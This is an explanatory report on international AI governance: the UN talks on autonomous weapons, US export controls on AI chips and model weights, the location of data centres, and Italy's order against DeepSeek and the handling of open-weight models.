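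AI models also require more hardware to make and use than PGP did. One man wrote the first version of PGP at home, and a copy worked just as well on a cheap computer in Latvia as on his own. A large AI model needs expensive chips both to train and to run. A government that controls the chips can therefore still limit what people do with a model after it has been copied, which it could not do with encryption software.

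That second chance helps less with small models, which run on ordinary computers, and it shrinks as hardware gets cheaper. A short-lived American control on model weights in 2025 exempted published weights. For weights that a company keeps on its own servers, Netscape is the closer comparison, because officials know whom to regulate and no public copies exist.

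## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The Wassenaar members struggled to write a rule on hacking tools because the same knowledge helps both attackers and the teams that fix security flaws. Diplomats in Geneva face a related difficulty in regulating weapons that choose their own targets, because new software can give that ability to an ordinary drone. They have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. These talks are the main attempt to apply a weapons-based rule to military AI. In November 2026 the members agreed to spend up to two more years writing an "instrument", but they did not agree on whether it will be legally binding.

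### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Such a weapon does not have to use AI. For example, a ship's gun can fire automatically at incoming missiles using radar and fixed rules.

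The CCW's expert group worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised over more than two years. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it only destroys objects.

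The word "identify" was a late addition to the definition. An earlier draft had only "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that the change was among the most disputed points in a week of talks in 2025. Each extra verb narrows the definition, because a weapon must perform every listed task to meet it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations speech-recognition transcript of the group's last session, In den Bosch said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. The chemical weapons ban, by contrast, is based on purpose.

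### One drone before and after an update

Suppose an army pilot watches video from a small drone carrying an explosive charge, picks out a truck and steers the drone into it. The drone is a remotely operated weapon, and the definition does not cover it.

The manufacturer then sends out new software that recognises military vehicles. The pilot can send the drone to a valley with orders to attack any tank it finds, and turn to other work. The drone has become an autonomous weapon, but its airframe, explosive and serial number are the same, so an inspector with a photograph could not tell the two versions apart. American and Russian officials could at least argue about the range of the 9M729 as a fixed property of the missile, whereas an army can change a drone's abilities overnight and change them back before an inspection.

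Because the definition is based on capability, the manufacturer cannot escape it by saying that it designed the drone for a human pilot. The army cannot escape it by keeping a pilot at the controls on most days, because the drone could still select targets alone. It is less clear whether the definition applies if the manufacturer installs the software but locks it until a customer pays for a code.

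In an intermediate case, a pilot might choose one particular convoy and let the drone guide itself over the last kilometre. In den Bosch distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen and a category from which the system chooses. The convoy seems to fall outside the definition, while a category such as "any tank in the valley" falls inside it.

An update can move a drone into the class, so it matters whether anyone has to check the drone again. The December draft said that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. In September, Ireland's delegate complained that the final report no longer required legal reviews after modification. The American delegate said the group needed more time on this question, among others.

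### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, one prohibiting certain autonomous weapons and the other regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for a protocol of this kind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would prohibit systems whose behaviour is unpredictable and systems that target people. Under its proposal, a sentry gun that shoots anyone who enters a border strip would be illegal, but a drone that attacks only tanks could be lawful, within limits.

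The first tier of the December draft was narrower. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It did not prohibit systems that target people, although it said states should restrict autonomous weapons to military objects. The second tier dealt with human control. It said, for instance, that commanders should be able to switch a system off in time and that the system should not be able to significantly change its own mission through machine learning without a person's involvement.

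Much of the first tier repeats existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law adds little unless it identifies those weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans sarin shells outright, so its members do not have to debate whether a particular use could be lawful.

The final report was weaker still. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, covers a preparatory meeting held the following week. Brazil's delegate said that the group had removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and had dropped the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France and Spain thought the two tiers had survived, but Cuba disagreed. The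 ICRC welcomed the report's statements that control and human judgement are necessary and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but said that the report mostly restates general rules and lacks the operational guidance that designers and soldiers need.

### Limits on area and time

Rules about place return in the second tier. The ICRC has recommended limits on duration and geographical scope since 2021. The December 2025 draft listed both, along with limits on the types of target and the number of attacks a system may make. It also said that states should keep the system within a defined perimeter. Neither the recommendation nor the draft is binding.

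A commander would set such a limit when planning an attack. Suppose she expects enemy tanks to cross a valley at dawn. She authorises a drone to attack tanks inside a five-by-four-kilometre rectangle, between 5:00 and 5:40, at most three times. Her staff load the coordinates and times into the drone, and its software must reject any target outside that area or period.

The limits matter because the laws of war require her to judge in advance whether civilians are likely to be hurt. Her staff can watch 20 square kilometres for 40 minutes and see that the farms are empty. Without a boundary, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could reach anything within about 67 kilometres in that time, an area of some 14,000 square kilometres, and nobody could say with confidence who would be on all the roads there. Doubling the flight time would quadruple the area.

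A software boundary can fail if the enemy jams satellite navigation, because the drone may be unable to determine whether it is inside the rectangle. A time limit and a way to shut the drone down are therefore useful safeguards. The December draft called for timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar mechanisms.

This kind of limit keeps a drone inside a set area for one mission, but does not otherwise restrict where the country can send its weapons. The next day, another commander can set a new area a thousand kilometres away and send the same drone there. A nuclear-weapon-free zone, by contrast, has a fixed boundary that nuclear weapons must stay outside.

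Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach. An enemy who examines a burnt-out truck does not know what area the commander set for the drone, whereas observers in Antarctica know where the treaty area begins. The evidence is in the commander's orders and the drone's records, which her own government keeps. The December draft therefore relied on states to investigate incidents through their internal mechanisms.

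### Who wanted what

CCW members decide by consensus, so one government can block any decision. The table groups some members by what their delegates said they wanted from the review conference, a meeting of all members held every five years. The statements come from the September transcripts.

| Position in September 2026 | Governments |
|---|---|
| Start negotiating an instrument | Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, South Africa, Switzerland |
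| Open to negotiations, but also to another mandate that everyone accepts | France |
| Agree on a new mandate within the CCW, without insisting on negotiations | Britain, China, Germany, Japan, South Korea |
| Continue expert work on legal and technical questions | India, Singapore, United States |
| No new restrictions, or no binding instrument | Russia, Turkey |

Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions. He argued that existing law applies to these weapons and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India worried that new rules might stigmatise the technology or hinder legitimate research.

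Supporters of negotiations answered that members had already talked for more than ten years. In 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Votes there need only a majority.

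### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night of the talks. A clear majority had at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was. This became a "protocol" and then, as supporters of a treaty made concessions to win over Russia and the United States, an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument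 "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the decision does not make a treaty much more likely, since any member can still reject the result in 2028.

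Accounts differ on how much the United States is to blame. Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both it and Russia. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on the Guardian's reporting, cites diplomats who said Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a compromise. The article also reports that China was willing to support a new protocol. It counts France among the opponents of binding rules, which is hard to reconcile with what the French delegate said in September.

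### The cluster munitions precedent

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to write them elsewhere. States did this after CCW members failed in 2006 to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and often leave some unexploded. Norway invited willing governments to separate talks, and in 2008 they adopted a complete ban in Dublin without giving the largest military powers a veto.

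The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 111 member states after Lithuania withdrew in March 2025. China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023.

The best argument for copying this process is that there may otherwise be no treaty. Governments that want strict rules could adopt them among themselves, including the bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel systems that were dropped from the consensus text. Their armies would have to comply, and they could forbid their companies to make or export the banned systems. A treaty may also influence countries that don't join. The United States had not joined the ban on cluster munitions, but Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing the political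 climate as well as falling orders.

Singapore's delegate argued the opposing case in September, saying that a binding treaty was the "gold standard" for many states, but that one without the states most able to develop and use these weapons would hardly be effective. South Korea and South Africa warned that moving the talks could split the rules between rival forums. States that joined such a treaty would also give up weapons that their enemies keep, and could no longer threaten to respond in kind. Lithuania, for example, left the cluster munitions ban because it feared Russia.

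Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise from outside than cluster munitions. Unexploded bomblets in a field show that someone has used a cluster munition, even if a government denies it, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a pilot or the software chose the target. A government could therefore deny using autonomy without much risk of contradiction.

A treaty without the major powers would therefore probably do more to restrict what its members buy and export than to protect people from Russian or American drones. It can be expected to achieve less than a universal ban, but that is a reason to wait for consensus only if Russia is likely to change its position by 2028. Governments could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere while still attending the talks in Geneva.

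## Export controls on AI chips and model weights

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on how powerful the chips are, but mainly on where they are going and who is buying them. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips made abroad with American technology, for example in a Taiwanese factory, even if the chips never enter the United States.

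Between January 2025 and November 2026, US officials wrote a worldwide system of caps on AI chip exports, abandoned it, created a way to sell better chips to China, and then extended the controls to chips that customers rent rather than buy.

### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) came out a week before Joe Biden left office. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800. The rule divided countries into three groups.

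| Where the buyer is based | Large chip orders | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No cap | No licence needed, with security conditions in some places |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Officials would normally refuse a licence | Officials would normally refuse a licence |
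| All other countries | Licences up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

The cap of 790 million TPP equalled about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A buyer outside the embargoed countries could also order about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to be this small, many of them from universities and hospitals.

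Companies could apply for approved status to build large data centres. A company from a partner country could put up to 7% of its computing power in any one country outside the partner group and up to 25% in all of them together. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Companies from most other countries could seek approval one country at a time, and each could install the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s in each approved country by 2027. They had to meet detailed security rules. For example, server rooms could have no windows, and sites needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

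The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for approved companies did not count towards a country's cap. A country with a cap of 50,000 chips could therefore have hosted several hundred thousand if US-vetted companies owned most of them. The caps did more to determine who ran the computing in a country than to limit how much there was.

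### The licence for model weights

The Diffusion Rule also contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls the first export controls on AI model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold.

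This part of the rule combined the weapons-based and territorial approaches to arms control. The threshold defined a class of powerful models, and whether a company could export one depended on the destination.

Published weights were exempt. An American developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of its best model to a bank in Switzerland, which was not among the 18 partners, and officials would normally have refused. But the developer could lawfully have published the same weights on its website, where anyone, including the bank, could download them. The encryption rules of the 1990s, by contrast, treated posting code online as an export.

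The exemption for published models also affected the threshold for closed ones. A closed model was not covered if its training had taken fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. For example, if the best published model performed as expected for 3 × 10^26 training operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 needed no licence. Controlling the weaker model would achieve little, since anyone could download a better one. But this meant that open-weight developers anywhere, including in China, could narrow the control by publishing stronger models.

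If a foreign company used American-designed chips to train a model above the threshold, the rule also covered the model's weights, even if no American had worked on them. Cloud companies that rented out chips for such training had to ask customers from outside the partner group whether they planned to export the weights.

To guard against theft over the network, approved companies had to calculate how quickly data could leave through each connection that gave access to the weights. If all the weights could leave in six months or less, the connection had to be a narrow, closely reviewed interface that answered only certain kinds of request. For a one-terabyte file of weights, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. The rule still let approved companies sell a model's answers to foreign customers, so it did little to prevent distillation.

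### The reversal in May 2025

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

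The diplomatic complaint had some merit. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the partner list, so Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the same group as most of the world. Because goods move freely within the EU's single market, a cap on chip exports to Poland but not to Germany would also have been hard to enforce.

Industry had objected from the start. In Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes a trade group warning that the controls would discourage the use of American technology. These critics stood to lose sales, and some of their claims were too broad. Nvidia said the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers, but outside the embargoed countries, an exception covered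 most chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

Officials never enforced the caps, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. The administration turned to promoting exports instead. According to the Federal Register (2026), it accepted proposals for an American AI Exports Program from April to June 2026. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally removed it, along with its licence requirement for model weights. The United States therefore no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights.

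### H200 chips for China

Older chip controls had stayed in force throughout. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company, anywhere in the world, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Officials previously presumed they would refuse such licences. They now decide case by case, and only if the exporter meets conditions that Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises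 License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes as strict. These include independent testing in the United States and proof that American customers have enough chips. The buyer must also screen its own customers to stop barred organisations using the chips remotely. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Trump also announced a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips, with exemptions for those that support the domestic supply chain.

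The rule, as published in the Federal Register, also limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, officials could license up to 100,000 for China. That would be twice the cap the Diffusion Rule had set for a country such as Poland or India, although Chinese buyers would need approval for each sale.

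### Renting, resale and subsidiaries

A rule based only on where a chip is delivered misses several ways of using it, the most obvious of which is renting. A company in Shanghai can train a model without bringing any chips into China by renting chips in Malaysia, sending its data and instructions over the internet, and downloading the finished weights.

Resale is another gap, because a dealer in a third country may buy chips for a local data centre and then resell them to an embargoed buyer. The exporter's paperwork is correct on the day of the sale, and the American authorities may learn of the diversion only months later, if at all. Servers are also much easier to move than SS-20 missiles, and nobody can recognise one in satellite images.

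Since 2023, the chip controls have applied to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in an embargoed country. Otherwise, a Beijing firm could avoid them by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) reports that the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about whether the controls still covered such subsidiaries, and that official guidance in May 2026 confirmed that they do.

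A separate measure, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, extended US restrictions on individually blacklisted companies to foreign firms at least half owned by them, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The government suspended the rule six weeks later, after Trump met Xi Jinping and China suspended its own new restrictions on rare-earth exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless officials extended it. Export controls can thus become part of the bargaining in a trade dispute, which makes it harder for companies to plan around them.

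### The remote access rule of November 2026

The current rule on renting, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from the embargoed countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is far fewer than developers use to train the largest models. Separate data centres count as one if they pool their work.

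The rule also covers indirect customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre rents its chips to a Singapore company that trains models for a client in China, the rule goes by the client's nationality. Suppliers must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This puts much of the checking on companies that want to keep selling chips, which is cheaper for the government than sending inspectors.

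Chips already abroad can also need a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a data centre in Thailand has served only local customers and then signs a large contract with a Chinese company, officials treat the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already had such customers were given 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Officials decide applications case by case. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt if the exporter reports them, so a Chinese online shop can still rent chips to recommend shoes to its customers.

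For countries where officials see a high risk of diversion, the rule again depends on the chip's destination. Any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence unless the recipient is an American-owned company, in which case the supplier must send monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for deals involving only certain approved companies.

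The government may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when the rule came out. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it before January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A data centre operator challenging the rule in court could plausibly argue that Congress had considered giving the bureau this power and had not done so.

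### Checking where a chip is

Customer records show who is supposed to use a chip, but they do not prove that the chip is still on site. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The Diffusion Rule had already asked some companies how they would show that chips had not left the approved country, and gave "the ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example.

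A ping is a short message that asks for an immediate reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres between the server and the chip. Light is slower in glass fibre, so the limit over an ordinary cable is about 100 kilometres.

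If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. The nearest part of mainland China's territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China. It could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Malaysia begins about a kilometre from Singapore, and a kilometre of fibre adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip.

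Precision therefore depends on how close the server is and how directly the cables run, since detours and network equipment add delay that makes a chip seem further away than it is. Using several servers in different cities can narrow down the location. A cheat can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Singapore unless someone extracts its secret key and answers from a machine near Singapore. The method can show that a chip in a distant country has not been moved to China, but it is poor at distinguishing between countries that are close together. It also cannot detect someone in Shanghai renting the chip remotely, because the chip itself is still in a permitted location.

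### Who has the data centres

A country can regulate AI computing on its territory only if AI computing takes place there. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a census in October 2023 of the six largest public cloud companies, three American and three Chinese. These companies group their data centres into regions, and customers choose which region to run their work in. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong and Taiwan separately. Only 30 of these countries had regions with the kinds of chip that AI developers mostly use.

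China had 27 such regions and the United States 22, together almost half the world's total. But the American ones had newer chips. Eight of the nine regions that offered the H100 were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries whose chips are suitable for training the "Compute North", those whose chips are more useful for running finished models the "Compute South", and those with neither "Compute Deserts". A government in the South could regulate how local companies use AI models but would have little say over how developers build them.

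The census counts regions rather than chips, and leaves out private clusters and chips such as Google's own. Companies have also built a lot since 2023, so the census is a better guide to the general pattern than to any one country's position today.

It also shows only where the machines are. To study who runs them, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 finished and planned data centre projects outside the United States. The projects were in 123 countries and had a total value of $360 billion. The data end in the third quarter of 2024.

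| Who operates the data centres | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Companies from the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Companies from other countries | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five of the projects, but those projects made up almost half of the investment. Richardson and colleagues combine this with another firm's estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the American government has some legal claim over about 76% of the total.

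That figure is probably too high. It is calculated using money as a proxy for computing power and a sample of projects as a proxy for all computing outside the United States. Chinese projects are badly under-reported, as the 5% suggests. But many of the projects with no known operator may have an American one. The 54% on American soil is the more reliable part of the estimate, and American control over that part is the least open to dispute.

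### One data centre, several governments

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. It rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Singapore whose parent is in Beijing.

Malaysia has territorial jurisdiction, so its officials can inspect the building, cut off the electricity or demand records. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States can regulate the operator because states may make rules for their own nationals abroad, including companies. Under the new American rule, 1,000 H100s are well over the limit, so the operator needs a licence from Washington to keep this customer. China may also make demands of the parent company, since its laws require Chinese firms to hand over data wherever they store it.

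These claims can conflict. If the United States refuses the licence, the operator has to cut the customer off, but a Malaysian court could order it to honour its contract. American officials cannot enter the building without Malaysia's permission, but they can fine the company at home and refuse it more chips, which threatens its whole business rather than one site. The company would probably obey the US government and pay damages in Malaysia. Richardson and colleagues expect host countries and the United States to negotiate over such cases, as they already do over police requests for data.

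If a Malaysian company ran the site, the United States could no longer rely on the operator's nationality, but the November rule would still apply because the chips are under American export law. The United States' main threat would then be to stop supplying chips, and it has said it may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. If the company used Chinese chips made without American technology, there would be no American exports to stop. A government that builds data centres to escape foreign control therefore has to consider who operates them and who makes the chips, as well as where they are.

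### Delay and substitution

The case for export controls is that China cannot yet make enough good chips, so each chip it fails to obtain slows its developers down. The census provides some evidence for this, since in October 2023 no public cloud region in China had the H100 and most relied on a chip from 2017. But many unrestricted countries also had old chips, because Nvidia's newest products tend to go to American customers first. One of the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed also suspected that any smuggled chips would be in private clusters, which the census did not count.

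The statements and actions of Chinese companies are better evidence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese firms have also rented chips in Southeast Asia on a scale that prompted a new American rule. They would have less reason to do so if they had plenty of chips at home.

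Critics argue that controls give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips and a reason to improve them. By May 2025, Huawei's Ascend chips were a serious enough alternative that the Commerce Department warned companies about the risks of using them. Beijing has encouraged the switch to domestic chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Richardson and colleagues also expect foreign buyers to find substitutes over time, although every AI project in their data whose chip type was known used American designs.

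The United States has also tried to slow substitution. Under the November rule, chip factories abroad need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the company that designed them is listed as approved or authorised. This makes it harder for a Chinese firm to design its own AI chip and have it made in Taiwan. The rule also burdens companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so any that lack approved status face immediate disruption.

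Both arguments are probably right, but over different periods. A chip shortage affects developers within the year, while a new chip industry takes many years to build. The controls are therefore likely to delay China now but create a stronger competitor later. That later risk is a poor argument for selling H200s to China, because the sales would reduce the delay at once and would keep China from replacing American chips with its own only if Beijing were content to depend on them. Its instructions to its own companies suggest that it is not.

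## Italy's DeepSeek order, the EU AI Act and open-weight models

American chip controls restrict the hardware that developers need to build a model, while European regulators have mostly acted on the use of finished models. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone with enough chips could run it without DeepSeek's help.

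### What the Italian order reached

The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), came two days after the authority first sent questions to the companies behind DeepSeek. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores, and that EU privacy law did not apply to them. The authority disagreed because people in Italy could still use the website. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union. The authority objected, among other things, that DeepSeek kept users' data in China and had no representative in the EU.

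A person in Italy could use DeepSeek's model in four ways.

| Way of using the model | Who receives the user's questions | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's phone app | DeepSeek | Covered, though the companies had already removed it from Italian stores |
| DeepSeek's website | DeepSeek | Covered, but the site still worked on the day of the order |
| A copy that another company hosts | The host | None, since the order named only the two DeepSeek companies |
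| A copy on the user's own machine | Nobody else | None |

Other companies often host DeepSeek's models. Epoch AI tested the later DeepSeek-V3.2 through DeepSeek's own service and through Fireworks, an American hosting company. A host that serves Italians also has to obey the GDPR, but the authority would have to bring a separate case against it. A host that keeps its data in Europe would also avoid one of the main complaints against DeepSeek.

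The order did not need to cover private copies of R1 to protect privacy, because someone who runs the model at home sends no questions to China. But it would have been a poor way to contain a dangerous ability. If R1 had been able to help someone make a nerve agent, the order would have restricted only the two routes that run through DeepSeek. People could still have used copies at other hosting companies, which can at least watch for misuse, or private copies, which nobody monitors.

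Even DeepSeek's own service seems to have stayed in use in Italy. In December 2025 the country's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised to warn users about false answers, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Although DeepSeek had earlier denied being in the Italian market, it promised to add a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type their questions, which suggests that people in Italy could still reach the site.

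Italy had more control over ChatGPT in 2023 than it later had over DeepSeek. After a similar order, OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and restored the service about four weeks later with more privacy information and an age check. Nobody could download ChatGPT's weights, so Italians had to wait, disguise their location or choose another product.

Other governments have also concentrated on DeepSeek's app and service. Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), which reprints a list from Reuters, records that new downloads stopped in South Korea in February 2025 and the service returned at the end of April. A German data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Australia banned it from government devices, and in October 2026 the United States told its civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Blasting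 News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). Banning DeepSeek from government computers can also cover private copies of the model, because the government owns the machines and can search them.

### Copying and running a trillion-parameter model

If a model's weights consist of one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the file is one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can copy those 8 trillion bits in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, if it carries nothing else and the disks at both ends keep up. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, the download takes about 22 hours.

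Running the model at a useful speed is harder, because the weights have to fit in the chips' own memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. The weights take up 1,000 of those, leaving 128 for the working memory used in conversations. Eight H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, have too little memory unless the owner compresses the weights to about half a byte each, which usually makes the model somewhat worse.

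The largest open-weight models are bigger than this example. The file for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Copying it over the same link would take about 21 minutes. Running the model requires at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and a configuration from Mozilla lists 64 or more. Most people who download the file therefore cannot run the model themselves, but a university or a medium-sized company could buy or rent the machines.

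Heavy use requires far more hardware. If each long conversation uses 2 gigabytes of working memory, a figure chosen only for illustration, the H200 server can hold at most 64 at once. A service with 100,000 simultaneous conversations would then need about 1,560 servers, or 12,500 chips. At the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for an eight-chip server, the service would draw about 16 megawatts before cooling. A single server draws about as much as a powerful electric shower, which is too little for an inspector to detect from satellite images or electricity bills.

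### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

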